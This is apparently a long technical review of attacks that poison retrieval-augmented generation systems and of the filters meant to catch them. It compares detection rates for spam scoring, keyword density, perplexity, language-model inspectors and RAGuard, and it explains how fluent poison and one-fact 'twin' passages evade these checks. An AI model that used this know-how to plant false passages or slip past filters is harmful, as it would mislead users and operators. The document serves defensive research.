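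The paper claims that FlippedRAG's detection rate "exhibits minimal divergence from those observed in clean data". This is fair for the 2.2-point gap at a threshold of 0.3, but not at lower thresholds. At 0.2, the filter flagged FlippedRAG's documents more than three times as often as clean ones. About half of FlippedRAG's documents scored above 0.15, while more than half of the clean ones scored below 0.1, so the added words clearly raise the score. "Minimal" would be accurate for prompt injection, static text and GARAG, whose rates were never more than 5.2 points above the clean rate. At every threshold, FlippedRAG was the second easiest of the seven attacks to flag, after PoisonedRAG.

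The team's practical conclusion, that it is difficult to detect FlippedRAG without wrongly removing clean data, is sounder. The table supports it, since the filter has to flag more than a fifth of the clean documents to catch half of FlippedRAG's.

### Five poisoned texts in a million documents

Even PoisonedRAG's texts are hard to find by scoring a whole corpus. Suppose an attacker plants five of them among a million clean documents and the operator sets the threshold at 0.25. The filter would flag 2.0% of the clean documents, or 20,000, and on average 88.8% of the poisoned texts, or about 4.4. Only about one in 4,500 flagged documents would be poisoned, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than 330 hours to check them all.

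| Threshold | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned texts flagged, out of 5 | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 890 |
| 0.25 | 20,000 | 4.4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 0.2 | 72,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 14,700 |

The 0.2 threshold is the worst of the three for this purpose, even though it has the widest gap between the two rates. The gap gives equal weight to a percentage point of clean documents and a percentage point of poisoned ones, but here one point is 10,000 clean documents or a twentieth of a poisoned document. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned at the same detection rate, the filter could flag only about one in 225,000 clean documents.

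The result is very different if the filter checks only retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and five are PoisonedRAG texts. With a threshold of 0.25, the filter removes about 4.4 of the poisoned passages and 0.1 of the clean ones. The detection and false-positive rates are the same, but half of the passages are poisoned instead of five in a million.

Removing an average of 4.4 of the five poisoned texts still leaves at least one behind for many questions. If the filter's errors were independent, it would remove all five only 55% of the time at a threshold of 0.25, but 90% of the time at 0.2. The true figures are probably higher, since texts that contain the same question are likely to have similar scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises the expected loss of clean passages from 0.1 to 0.36, which may be acceptable when one surviving poisoned text can change the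 answer.

These figures assume that the filter removes 2% of clean passages even when they match the question. The rate may be higher for matching passages, because they tend to repeat the rarer words of their subject. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, spamicity was about 2.5 times as likely to remove passages that answered the question as clean passages in general. The same ratio here would raise the rate to about 5%, and the filter would remove an average of 0.25 passages from the five clean ones. That is still a small loss, but the removed passage may be the best one.

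### Counting the question's words

FlippedRAG also measured keyword density, the percentage of a document's words that appear in the user's question. Search engine specialists have long used this measure to look for keyword stuffing. The paper calculated the density of each whole document and of its densest stretches of 20, 50 and 100 words. The table gives the averages.

| Documents | Whole document | Densest 20 words | Densest 50 words | Densest 100 words |
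|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | 6.35 | 13.23 | 8.51 | 6.82 |
| PoisonedRAG | 18.39 | 52.90 | 24.41 | 18.39 |
| PAT | 6.16 | 13.03 | 8.38 | 6.64 |
| Disinformation | 5.28 | 7.67 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| GARAG | 4.39 | 10.00 | 6.04 | 4.78 |
| Clean | 4.39 | 10.01 | 6.04 | 4.78 |

The densest 20-word stretch of a PoisonedRAG document contains between ten and eleven words from the question, compared with two in a clean document and fewer than three in a FlippedRAG document. The FlippedRAG paper cites Hui and colleagues, who suggest that a normal web page has a keyword density of 3% to 8%. PoisonedRAG's average is above 16%, and FlippedRAG's is within the normal range.

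Using 20-word stretches makes the measure harder to evade by putting a copied question in the middle or at the end of a passage, or by surrounding it with hundreds of ordinary words. If a PoisonedRAG text's densest 20 words were part of a 1,000-word document that otherwise had the density of clean text, the whole document's density would be only 5.4%, but the density of those 20 words would still be about 53%.

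The team reported only averages, not how many clean documents would exceed a given limit. Help pages that print a common question might well exceed it.

The figures for GARAG and for clean documents are almost identical, which suggests that the clean documents were the same ProCon passages before the attack, although the paper does not state this. If so, the 2.0% rate for clean documents at 0.25 comes from passages on the subject of a question, and would be a better estimate for retrieved passages than for a million documents on many subjects.

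### PoisonedRAG texts are too easy to predict

The team measured perplexity with GPT-2 and compared each attack's score distribution with that of clean documents. FlippedRAG's distribution was close to the clean one, while PoisonedRAG and Disinformation texts had abnormally low perplexity.

A standard perplexity filter removes documents that score too high, so it would miss both. PoisonedRAG's texts score lower than normal writing, which helps explain why the filter did so poorly in Zou and colleagues' original test.

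The team attributes the low scores to the language model that wrote the texts, since such models tend to produce predictable wording. Repetition may also contribute. *Order-Disorder* (2022), which introduced PAT, notes that repeated words can have low perplexity, which lets clumsy texts pass a perplexity filter. But Disinformation texts also had abnormally low perplexity, and they do not contain a copied question, so machine writing is probably the main cause.

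A filter could also flag unusually low perplexity. That might work in a collection written entirely by people, and MS MARCO's passages date from before chatbots were common. In a newer corpus, many honest documents will be partly machine-written and will probably have low perplexity too. As the tests of the DEJA attack showed, the low-perplexity documents may include the most reliable ones.

The result also depends on which language model the attacker uses. FlippedRAG warns that a poor choice would make PoisonedRAG and Disinformation much easier to detect. An attacker could presumably choose a model whose writing is closer to ordinary text.

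### Could short texts explain the result?

The utility-based score tends to be higher for short texts, so part of PoisonedRAG's high detection rate might come from length rather than the copied question. FlippedRAG does not report document lengths, but the keyword densities allow a rough estimate. If the densest 100 words have the same density as the whole document, the document cannot be much longer than 100 words. By this reasoning, PoisonedRAG's texts had between about 50 and 100 words, Disinformation texts had no more than about 50, and many clean documents had more than 100.

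Disinformation texts therefore serve as a comparison. A language model wrote them too, and they are even shorter than PoisonedRAG's texts, but they don't contain the copied question. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter flagged 11.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of clean documents and 98.0% of PoisonedRAG texts. Shortness and machine writing together seem to account for only a few points of the difference between PoisonedRAG texts and clean documents. The comparison is inexact because the opinions in the PoisonedRAG texts were more extreme and may have repeated the question's words more often, but length alone can hardly explain the difference.

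*Order-Disorder* found similar evidence when it placed either the query or a six-word PAT string in front of passages on unrelated subjects. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter flagged 80% of the passages with a copied query and 14% of those with PAT strings. Both sets of texts were short, so their length cannot explain the gap. The paper used only 50 samples and did not report how often the filter flagged clean passages.

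PoisonedRAG's rate of 98.0% is higher than the 80% for copied queries in *Order-Disorder*. A likely reason is that the rest of a PoisonedRAG text shares the question's subject and repeats some of its words, whereas the passages in *Order-Disorder* were irrelevant to the query.

### Why the thresholds range from 0.05 to 0.65

Studies of spamicity have used such different thresholds that their numbers mean little side by side.

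| Study | Texts | Thresholds | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole web pages | 0.65 | Shown only indirectly, in curves |
| Wu and colleagues | Long web documents, probably shortened | 0.05 to 0.08 | Not reported |
| *Order-Disorder* | Short passages | 0.1 to 0.3 | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Short passages | 0.16 | 30.3% |
| *FlippedRAG* | Passages, many over 100 words | 0.1 to 0.3 | 41.6% to 0.3% |

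All of these studies trace their filter to Zhou and Pei, and the survey by Liu and colleagues calls it the usual choice for testing attacks. But *FlippedRAG* does not give a formula for the filter or explain how it measured a word's rarity. The paper cites the 2009 browser plug-in, whose term module used the utility-based score. The description of *FlippedRAG*'s public code archive lists programs for the attack but does not mention the filter.

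Of the clean documents, 58.4% scored below 0.1, which could not have happened if the filter had combined the 2008 formula with the logarithm. The utility-based score can never be lower than the average weight of a text's keywords divided by the largest weight. With 500,000 documents and a base-10 logarithm, the largest possible weight is 5.7. For a text to score below 0.1, its keywords would need an average weight below 0.57. A typical keyword would then appear in more than a quarter of all documents, and ordinary passages don't have keywords that common.

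The plain ratio fits better, and it could also explain why studies of long documents use lower thresholds. None of the texts in the next table is keyword-stuffed. Each uses its rarest keyword once, and that keyword appears in 100 of a million documents. The other keywords each appear in 10,000.

| Keyword occurrences | Distinct keywords | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 0.25 |
| 55 | 42 | 0.11 |
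| 200 | 120 | 0.04 |

A longer text has more repetitions that could have been of its rarest word, so its score falls further below the maximum. A threshold of 0.08 would flag the two shorter texts, while a threshold of 0.2 would flag only the shortest. An operator who applied a threshold from a study of long documents to short passages could lose a large share of the corpus.

Judging by the Disinformation results, the measured effect of length seems smaller than in these invented texts. It is also possible that the software doesn't follow the 2008 formula at all. *Order-Disorder* describes the filter as judging a passage paired with a query, but the 2008 formula doesn't include a query. If the software counts only the query's words, or gives them extra weight, it would give most clean documents low scores and PoisonedRAG texts high ones.

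By the 2008 formula, copying a question into a short text may change the score very little. With the same rarity weights as above, a text with 25 keyword occurrences, 21 distinct keywords and the rarest word used once scores 0.24. Adding a question that repeats the rarest word and three of the others raises the actual total, but it also raises the maximum possible total, because all four added occurrences could have gone to the rarest word. The score rises only to 0.25. The effect is larger if all four words are very rare, but given this example, the jump from 11.6% for Disinformation to 98.0% for PoisonedRAG looks surprisingly large for a score that ignores the query.

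This uncertainty affects where a filter can be placed. If the score depends on the query, it could not be used to check documents as they enter the corpus, and the calculation for a million documents would apply only to a sweep that used a list of likely questions. The gap between PoisonedRAG and clean documents would still be real, but a filter built from the published formula might not reproduce it. Both *Order-Disorder* and Chen and colleagues note that Microsoft's advertising service had validated the method, but that does not support any particular threshold for short passages.

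### What stealth cost in changed opinions

Comparing each attack's effect on opinions with its detection rate gives a rough idea of how much influence the attacker lost by avoiding the spam filter. The opinion figures below come from the team's test of rewording the user's question, a defence that Zou and colleagues had also tried. They show how often each attack moved the system's answer towards the desired opinion, with and without the defence. Both a change from opposition to neutrality and a complete reversal counted as successes. The average shift uses a scale on which opposition is 0, neutrality is 1 and support is 2.

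| Attack | Flagged at 0.2 | Answers moved | Average shift | Answers moved after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 98.0% | 56.7% | 0.76 | 43.3% |
| FlippedRAG | 24.8% | 63.3% | 0.70 | 40.0% |
| PAT | 19.0% | 43.3% | 0.50 | 30.0% |
| Disinformation | 11.6% | 40.0% | 0.43 | 20.0% |

Across 30 topics, FlippedRAG moved 19 answers and PoisonedRAG moved 17, but FlippedRAG shifted the average opinion slightly less. After rewording, PoisonedRAG led by 13 to 12. The team attributes PoisonedRAG's smaller loss to the copied question.

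Neither lead is reliable. Another table in the same paper gives FlippedRAG a success rate of 53.3% with Llama-3 and the Contriever retriever when the aim was to produce support. PAT's results under those conditions exactly match its results in the rewording test, so the two tests probably used the same setup, but FlippedRAG's success rate is ten points lower in this table. At 53.3%, it would have moved 16 answers, one fewer than PoisonedRAG. On this evidence, an attacker who gave up the copied question lost little or no effectiveness.

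FlippedRAG takes more work and access than PoisonedRAG's black-box version, which needs only the target question. The attacker has to train an imitation of the retriever, which is possible only if the system reveals enough about the passages it retrieves. PAT, which skips that training, moved 13 answers.

Among the three attacks that did not copy the question, the more effective ones were also easier to flag. Training the imitation retriever raised the success rate from 43.3% to between 53.3% and 63.3%, and the detection rate at a threshold of 0.2 from 19.0% to 24.8%, probably because the better model chose words closer to those of the question. A spam filter may therefore limit such attacks somewhat, although at that threshold it still missed about three quarters of FlippedRAG's documents.

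Controversial questions may also be harder to protect than factual ones. The team tested RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then builds a final answer from recurring keywords. In its developers' tests, RobustRAG held attacks on factual questions to success rates of about 5% or less. FlippedRAG still moved 40.0% of answers towards support and 46.7% towards opposition against this defence, compared with 36.7% and 33.3% for PoisonedRAG. The team's explanation is that a false fact usually depends on one specific wrong answer, whereas a one-sided passage expresses its opinion in many different words, some of which are likely to survive the keyword filtering.

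The altered answers also affected readers' opinions. The team had 54 people use a question-answering service, half before the attack and half after, and then rate their own opinions on three topics from 1 to 7. The team reports a shift of about 20% towards the promoted side.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, extended the approach from single questions to groups of related ones. Their attack first uses a language model to work missing points about the topic into a document, then adds words to the start, as FlippedRAG does. They found perplexity detection, random masking of words and re-ranking inadequate as defences, and do not list spam scoring among those they tried. Spreading the relevant words through a document might keep any one passage from looking stuffed, but it could also raise their density across the whole text.

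## Poison written to read naturally: tests from 2025 and 2026

PoisonedRAG's black-box texts contain a copied question, and its white-box texts often open with disconnected words. Developers of several newer attacks have tried to remove such signs and tested how well people or software can still detect their texts. The most thorough tests are in *SilentRetrieval*, by Jiachen Qian of City University of Hong Kong. Each of its poisoned texts looks like an ordinary passage of roughly 100 words on the subject of the question, with the false claim in a closing sentence that matches the style of the rest.

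Three other studies cover different kinds of text. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested passages of about 30 words that state the false answer more than once. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted five differently worded texts for each question. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), who did not write the 2023 benchmark of detectors, planted a single long document without knowing what users would ask. The table shows how each study checked whether its texts could pass as clean.

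| Attack | Human judges | Perplexity | Language-model inspector | Spamicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilentRetrieval | Yes | Yes | GPT-4 | No |
| Confundo | No | Yes, but no filter | No | No |
| MIRAGE | No | Yes | GPT-4o mini | No |
| CPA-RAG | No | Yes | No | No |

The empty last column matters because a text with low perplexity can still have a high spam score, as PoisonedRAG's texts did in the FlippedRAG study.

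### Ten annotators and 600 documents

For *SilentRetrieval*, ten annotators with experience in language research read 600 documents in random order. The set contained 150 clean documents and 150 each of SilentRetrieval texts, PoisonedRAG texts and the older passages of Zhong and colleagues, which rank well but mean little to a reader. The annotators rated each document from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Qian combined their ratings and counted a document as flagged if its suspicion score was 4 or higher.

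| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Sounds factual | Suspicion | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The annotators flagged 22 SilentRetrieval texts and 11 clean ones. If people found both groups equally suspicious, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Qian warns that the result doesn't prove the SilentRetrieval texts are indistinguishable from clean ones and that a larger sample might reveal a difference. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 285 documents per group, nearly twice as many as this one used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

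The average ratings also suggest that the gap is real. SilentRetrieval texts scored 0.49 to 0.67 of a point lower than clean ones on all four qualities, with the largest difference in how factual they sounded. Annotators judged only whether a passage read like a statement of fact, not whether it was true, so the false sentence may have seemed slightly odd to them even when its grammar was fine. In the first PRADA study, by comparison, judges accepted altered documents only three percentage points less often than the originals.

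The study may still make SilentRetrieval look more natural than it would elsewhere. Half of the documents came from the two cruder attacks, and a slightly stiff paragraph looks good next to a string of disconnected words. On the other hand, the annotators knew they were rating suspicion, and an editor skimming new documents would probably be less alert.

The PoisonedRAG figure is harder to interpret, because *SilentRetrieval* does not specify which version of that attack Qian rebuilt. It was probably the white-box version, since the rebuilt texts had an average perplexity of 412.6 on Natural Questions (NQ) and took 12 minutes each to produce, whereas copying a question takes no time. Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 487.8 for white-box texts and 63.2 for black-box ones. If this reading is right, the 56.7% measures how often people notice a garbled opening and is little evidence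 of how they would react to a copied question in normal English.

Qian also asked three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia whether passages would survive a first review of new pages. They expected 78% of 50 SilentRetrieval passages to survive, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for Zhong and colleagues' passages. The study included no genuine passages, so we don't know how many of those the volunteers would have rejected. Qian treats the result as preliminary evidence of how plausible the texts look, because real Wikipedia editors can also check an account's history and return to a page later.

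### Perplexity filters at the attacker's own limit

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian used a filter that flags passages with perplexity above 50. About 95% of clean NQ passages score below 48.6, so the filter should wrongly flag slightly under 5% of them. It flagged 94.2% of Zhong and colleagues' poisoned passages, 78.6% of PoisonedRAG's and 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. The attack discards any text that scores above 50, so a filter with the same limit is bound to miss nearly everything. Some texts exceeded the limit in the test only because the filter was a separate program that processed the passages slightly differently.

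A lower threshold would make the attacker's task harder. When Qian capped the perplexity of the attack's texts at 30, the share that reached the top ten fell from 84.6% to 76.3%. The attack's success rate, with Llama-2 writing the answers and GPT-4 judging them, fell from 57.5% to 49.2%. But clean passages have an average perplexity of 28.4, so a filter set at 30 would also remove a large share of them.

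The other studies also found that fluent poison has ordinary or low perplexity. Li and colleagues report an average perplexity of 43.0 for their texts, below the 49.2 they measured for natural text. A perplexity filter changed their attack's success rate by at most about five points, but cut white-box PoisonedRAG's success rate to below 10%. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with a newer language model and found that MIRAGE's distribution closely matched that of clean documents.

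These results don't give other operators a threshold they could copy. Both studies used GPT-2, but clean text averaged 28.4 in Qian's study and 49.2 in Li and colleagues'. Qian's threshold of 50 might therefore remove much of Li and colleagues' clean text.

Confundo's texts, by contrast, had unusually low perplexity. They averaged 13.1, compared with 23.4 for the Harry Potter collection in which Hu and colleagues planted them. Hu and colleagues list 50.2 and 94.8 for two other attacks, AuthChain and Joint-GCG. Repetition probably explains part of Confundo's low value, which they present as a sign of natural writing. Perplexity rose to 46.1 when they stopped rewarding the text generator for closeness to the question.

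Like PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, the poisoned texts from Hu and colleagues would probably pass a filter that flags only high perplexity. The researchers did not run such a filter, but they compared perplexity scores and then tested the attack against re-ranking and rewording.

### Language models as inspectors

An inspector is a language model used to check whether a document looks poisoned. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can use a passage's meaning as well as its wording. In Qian's test, GPT-4 flagged 89.3% of Zhong and colleagues' passages, 71.4% of PoisonedRAG's and 14.2% of SilentRetrieval's. The last figure is very close to the human rate of 14.7%. But *SilentRetrieval* gives no rate for clean passages in this test, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 was better than the annotators at distinguishing poisoned passages from clean ones.

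Chen and colleagues did measure errors on clean documents. They gave GPT-4o mini equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical literature. The table shows the share of each attack's documents that the model caught.

| Attack | Poisoned documents caught |
|---|---|
| GCG, machine-optimised strings | 100% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 86.4% |
| Prompt injection | 27.6% |
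| MIRAGE | 2.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 1.1% |
| PARADOX, reversed facts in fluent text | 0.6% |

GPT-4o mini flagged no clean documents in any of these tests. It was evidently very reluctant to call anything poisoned, and an instruction to be stricter might have caught more poisoned documents but caused some false alarms. The study reports only this one balance between missed poison and false alarms. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are more than two years old, so a current model might do better.

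GPT-4o mini missed nearly all of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts, although a spamicity filter had caught 98% of such texts in the FlippedRAG study. The two studies used different collections and adapted the attack in different ways, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a language model that judges whether a text makes sense may not flag a question followed by an answer, while a count of rare words can detect the repetition.

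In another test, a language model ranked documents from seven attacks by fluency and coherence, with higher ranks for more natural text. Chen and colleagues call this a stealthiness rank, but the model did not rate how suspicious the documents seemed. The ranking also left out clean documents. The seven average ranks add up to 28, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 7, which leaves no room for an eighth group. The test therefore shows which of the seven attacks produces the most natural text, but not whether any of that text reads like genuine documents.

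Even in this comparison, MIRAGE came first on all three collections only when one document had to distort many facts at once. When the attack targeted a single fact, MIRAGE had the best average rank on financial reports (5.76), but black-box PoisonedRAG beat it on BioASQ (5.79 to 5.64), and PARADOX beat it on news events (5.67 to 5.54).

### The question's words are often still there

Some texts that pass for natural in these studies contain copied questions, which a check could detect. Li and colleagues print 15 sample texts, five for each of three questions, and 13 of them contain the complete question word for word, apart from capital letters. The question is often part of a longer sentence, such as one saying that people wonder when the Winnie the Pooh books came out. One sample makes the ungrammatical claim that Elton John "wrote the song who wrote the song".

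Fifteen samples may not represent the whole set, but they suggest that low perplexity and few grammar errors don't reliably show whether a text copies its question. The filter in *CamoDocs*, which compares parts of a passage with the user's question, would probably catch most of these samples. FilterRAG, which *InceptionRAG* used to test its own attack, also checks for overlap with the query. Li and colleagues tried neither approach.

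Li and colleagues tried removing near-duplicates, which reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success by an average of 19.2% and CPA-RAG's by 6.5%. In Zou and colleagues' original test of PoisonedRAG, removing exact duplicates by hash had no effect. The texts CPA-RAG plants for a single question differ more from one another than PoisonedRAG's do. Using a similarity measure based on meaning, Li and colleagues classed 33% of CPA-RAG pairs as redundant, compared with 63% for PoisonedRAG and 16% for natural text.

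Confundo's published sample shows how a spam score might respond to a short, repetitive text. The question is which house in the Harry Potter stories now has the Quaffle, a ball used in Quidditch. The 20-word poison contains "Slytherin" three times and "Quaffle", "currently" and "possession" twice each. Its other keyword is "answer".

Suppose that "Slytherin" and "Quaffle" each appear in 100 of a million documents, and the other keywords in 10,000 each. Under the 2008 formula, with rarity calculated as a plain ratio, the sample scores 0.72. A clean sentence with no repeated keywords would score even higher, at 1, so the score can't distinguish the sample from clean text when the poison stands alone.

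The results change if the poison is in a longer chunk, as it would be in the system that Hu and colleagues attacked. The next table shows the sample with 30 ordinary keyword occurrences added, for a total of 40 occurrences of 33 distinct keywords, alongside clean chunks of the same size.

| Chunk | Score |
|---|---|
| Contains the Confundo sample | 0.57 |
| Clean, names Slytherin and the Quaffle once each | 0.26 |
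| Clean, names them twice each | 0.47 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the poisoned chunk, but the margin is narrow. An honest account of a Quidditch match would naturally repeat both names, and with three mentions of each it would score 0.68 and be flagged too. These scores were calculated from an invented corpus, not measured in a test, but they suggest that a spam score could detect some of Confundo's repetition.

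### Rewriting the text leaves the claim in place

Rewording the question or the retrieved passages should considerably weaken an attack that depends on particular wording. Hu and colleagues measured an 88% success rate for Confundo without a defence when the language model Llama3-8b wrote the answers. The rate fell to 81% when they reworded the questions, 76% when they reworded the retrieved passages and 73% when they reworded both. With Qwen3-8b, rewording both lowered the rate from 88% to 83%.

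Rewording had even less effect on the other attacks. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of MIRAGE on BioASQ. The poisoned document reached the top five results 757 times, and the false claim appeared in 593 answers. Rewording the questions reduced that to 558, and rewording the documents to 563. Li and colleagues found that rewording the question generally changed CPA-RAG's success rate by no more than about one percentage point. They also planted texts in a commercial RAG service from Alibaba, which then answered "Rome" instead of "Italy" when asked where Aeneas went after Carthage. They give examples from this test but no success rate.

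Faithfully rewording a passage removes strange phrases but keeps false statements. Rewording therefore works best against poison that contains a string tuned to one retriever. When attacks still succeed after rewording, most of that success must come from what the passage claims.

### Why a false passage can look exactly like a true one

Return to the invented Elmford footbridge, which opened in 1958. An attacker could copy the accurate passage about it and change only the year:

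- True: "The Elmford footbridge opened in 1958 after two years of construction."
- False: "The Elmford footbridge opened in 1962 after two years of construction."

Both sentences have the same length and grammar and share every keyword except the year. If "1958" and "1962" are equally rare in the corpus, the sentences have the same spam score. Their embeddings will be nearly identical, so a retriever will rank them close together. Their perplexity will also be similar, unless the language model used to measure it assigns a much higher probability to the year the bridge actually opened.

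If every false passage in a collection has a true twin with the same spam score, a filter flags both twins or neither at any threshold. Its detection rate on the false passages therefore equals its false-positive rate on the true twins, so catching half of the false passages means removing half of the true twins as well. Adding more measures of style doesn't help if the twins match on those too. Telling them apart takes information from outside the text, such as another source, the document's origin or prior knowledge of the subject.

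This argument shows that no filter based on wording can catch every false passage, but the tests suggest that attackers don't usually achieve such a perfect match. The Elmford twin would be a weak attack wherever the corpus also contains the true passage, because the retriever would probably return both and the language model would have to choose between them. To succeed reliably, an attacker has to make the false passage rank higher or sound more convincing than the true one, and that can leave traces.

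In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian tested an untuned version of the attack that added a false sentence to an otherwise unchanged genuine passage. Its texts had an average perplexity of 26.1, slightly below that of clean passages, but only 38.2% of them reached the top ten and only 14.7% of answers gave the false claim. The tuned version raised those rates to 84.6% and 57.5%, and perplexity to 32.4. Joint-GCG, which puts less emphasis on fluency, succeeded on 62.8% of the questions, but with a perplexity of 156.3.

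Natural wording doesn't always make an attack weaker, as AttChain's results had already suggested. When Hu and colleagues stopped rewarding Confundo for fluency, its text became less readable, with perplexity rising from 13.1 to 64.1, and its success rate fell from 88% to 77% with one language model and 72% with the other.

An inspector with prior knowledge of the facts can catch some false passages, whatever their style. It would probably do best on well-known facts, such as the speed of light, but poison that contradicts those tends to fail anyway because the language model that writes the answer has the same knowledge. Qian attributes about 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures to cases of this kind.

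## RAGuard and other filters that add further signals

A filter that relies on one score misses any poison that looks normal on that score. Several newer filters therefore combine scores or look for evidence beyond the wording. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed one of them, RAGuard, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, because averaging perplexity over a whole passage can hide a garbled part. An unrelated system by Kolhe, Kumar and colleagues is also called RAGuard. They trained BERT to spot rewritten passages but had not yet tested their system on PoisonedRAG.

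### RAGuard's three tests

RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the language model needs, 15 instead of five in the experiments, so that clean passages can replace the ones it removes. It splits each passage in two, roughly in the middle or at a punctuation mark, and computes for each half

f = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n.

Here p₁ is the probability that a language model gives the first word, p₂ the probability it gives the second, and so on. The result is the logarithm of the perplexity. The three tests are:

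- perplexity difference, PD = f(first half) − f(second half)
- perplexity maximum, PM = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)
- text similarity, TS = the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage.

RAGuard scores 1,000 random texts from the corpus to find out which values are normal. It removes a passage if its PD is among the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample's values, or if its PM or TS is among the highest 2.5%. The language model then gets the best five of the remaining passages. The method needs no examples of poisoned text.

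The table shows four invented passages, each split into two halves of equal length. Every word within a half has the same probability, and the logarithms are natural.

| Passage | Word probability, first half | Word probability, second half | Perplexity of the whole | PD | PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 in 45 | 1 in 45 | 45 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Garbled opening, fluent claim | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 45 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
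| Garbled throughout | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 200 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Copied question, fluent claim | 1 in 25 | 1 in 12 | 17 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The clean passage and the one with a garbled opening have the same perplexity as a whole, but not when each half is measured separately. Suppose the limits set from the random texts are −1.5 and 1.5 for PD and 4.8 for PM. Both tests then flag the passage with the garbled opening. Only PM flags the one that is garbled throughout, because its halves have equally high perplexity.

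The copied question passes both tests. FlippedRAG's measurements showed that machine-written poison tends to be unusually predictable, but PM ignores low values, so only the similarity test can catch such a passage.

That test is hard to understand as published. A retriever picks the passages most similar to the question, so clean passages score high too. In the NQ corpus, about 67,000 texts fall in the 2.5% most similar to a question, and RAGuard looks only at the top 15. If it sets the limit by comparing its random texts with the user's question, it should remove nearly everything the retriever returns. It didn't in the experiments, so the software probably sets the limit in a way the paper doesn't describe. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that embeddings alone may not separate poisoned passages from relevant clean ones.

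### RAGuard's results against PoisonedRAG

Cheng and colleagues used 100 questions per collection, planted five texts for each question and measured perplexity with GPT-2. The table gives detection rates for PoisonedRAG, with false-positive rates in brackets. The window filter is an older method that scores a text one section at a time.

| Filter | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 59.3% (69.7%) | 58.4% (39.6%) | 41.3% (70.4%) |
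| Window filter | 70.8% (20.4%) | 71.5% (19.7%) | 72.6% (19.3%) |
| RAGuard, all three tests | 96.2% (2.8%) | 92.4% (3.9%) | 94.1% (9.9%) |
| PD and PM | 89.3% (4.3%) | 65.0% (2.5%) | 70.5% (4.6%) |
| TS only | 69.5% (4.7%) | 20.2% (13.5%) | 49.8% (11.7%) |
| PD and TS | 92.8% (40.0%) | 94.1% (46.0%) | 93.2% (43.1%) |
| PM and TS | 94.5% (14.3%) | 92.0% (17.4%) | 92.5% (16.3%) |
| Whole-text perplexity and TS | 81.0% (13.3%) | 57.6% (13.5%) | 73.6% (16.9%) |

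PD and PM, which use halved texts, together caught more poisoned passages than whole-text perplexity on every collection and flagged far fewer clean ones.

But the ablation, which removes one signal at a time, doesn't fit the published rule. If one unusual value is enough to remove a passage, dropping a test can never raise the false-positive rate, yet dropping PM raised it from 2.8% to 40.0% on NQ. The detection rates on MS MARCO don't fit the rule either. PD and PM together caught 65.0% of the poison and TS alone caught 20.2%, so all three could catch at most 85.2%, even if they never flagged the same passage. The paper reports 92.4%. The variants must have used other thresholds or another rule, so the ablation cannot show how much each test contributes.

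Cheng and colleagues also concentrated on white-box attackers, who know the retriever's parameters, because they are stronger opponents. This probably made the poison easier for a perplexity filter to detect, since white-box texts, unlike black-box ones, often have a garbled opening.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) shows that a perplexity filter's miss rate depends heavily on the texts. A GPT-2 threshold on whole-text perplexity missed all of PoisonedRAG's own NQ passages, with or without the copied question, but only 6.2% of the poison that the researchers generated from the same template for a medical corpus. With the question included, the NQ passages had an AUC of 0.77, so perplexity ranked them as more suspicious than clean passages in most pairs, but none crossed the threshold.

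With no attack, RAGuard flagged 4.3% of clean passages on NQ, 2.5% on MS MARCO and 6.3% on HotpotQA. PD alone should flag about 5% of random clean texts, since it cuts off both ends of the range, but retrieved passages are not a random sample and may be more uniform. Cheng and colleagues say the lost passages were mostly irrelevant or poor. Their questions were unlikely to reveal any harm from the losses, because GPT-3.5 answered every NQ question correctly without an attack, even when the whole-text filter flagged 19.7% of the clean passages.

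### Attacks meant to evade RAGuard

Cheng and colleagues also tried two attacks meant to get past the filter. In one, GPT-4 wrote the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote poisoned texts to resemble clean ones. RAGuard caught 92.3% to 95.7% of the GPT-4 texts across five collections and 97.7% to 99.2% of the human-rewritten ones. False-positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 10.0%.

On MS MARCO, rewriting the poisoned texts by hand raised the detection rate from 92.4% to 99.2%. This is odd, because natural wording should help the texts evade two tests based on perplexity. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps TS caught the rewritten texts because they stayed closer to the question, but TS did badly on MS MARCO when used alone.

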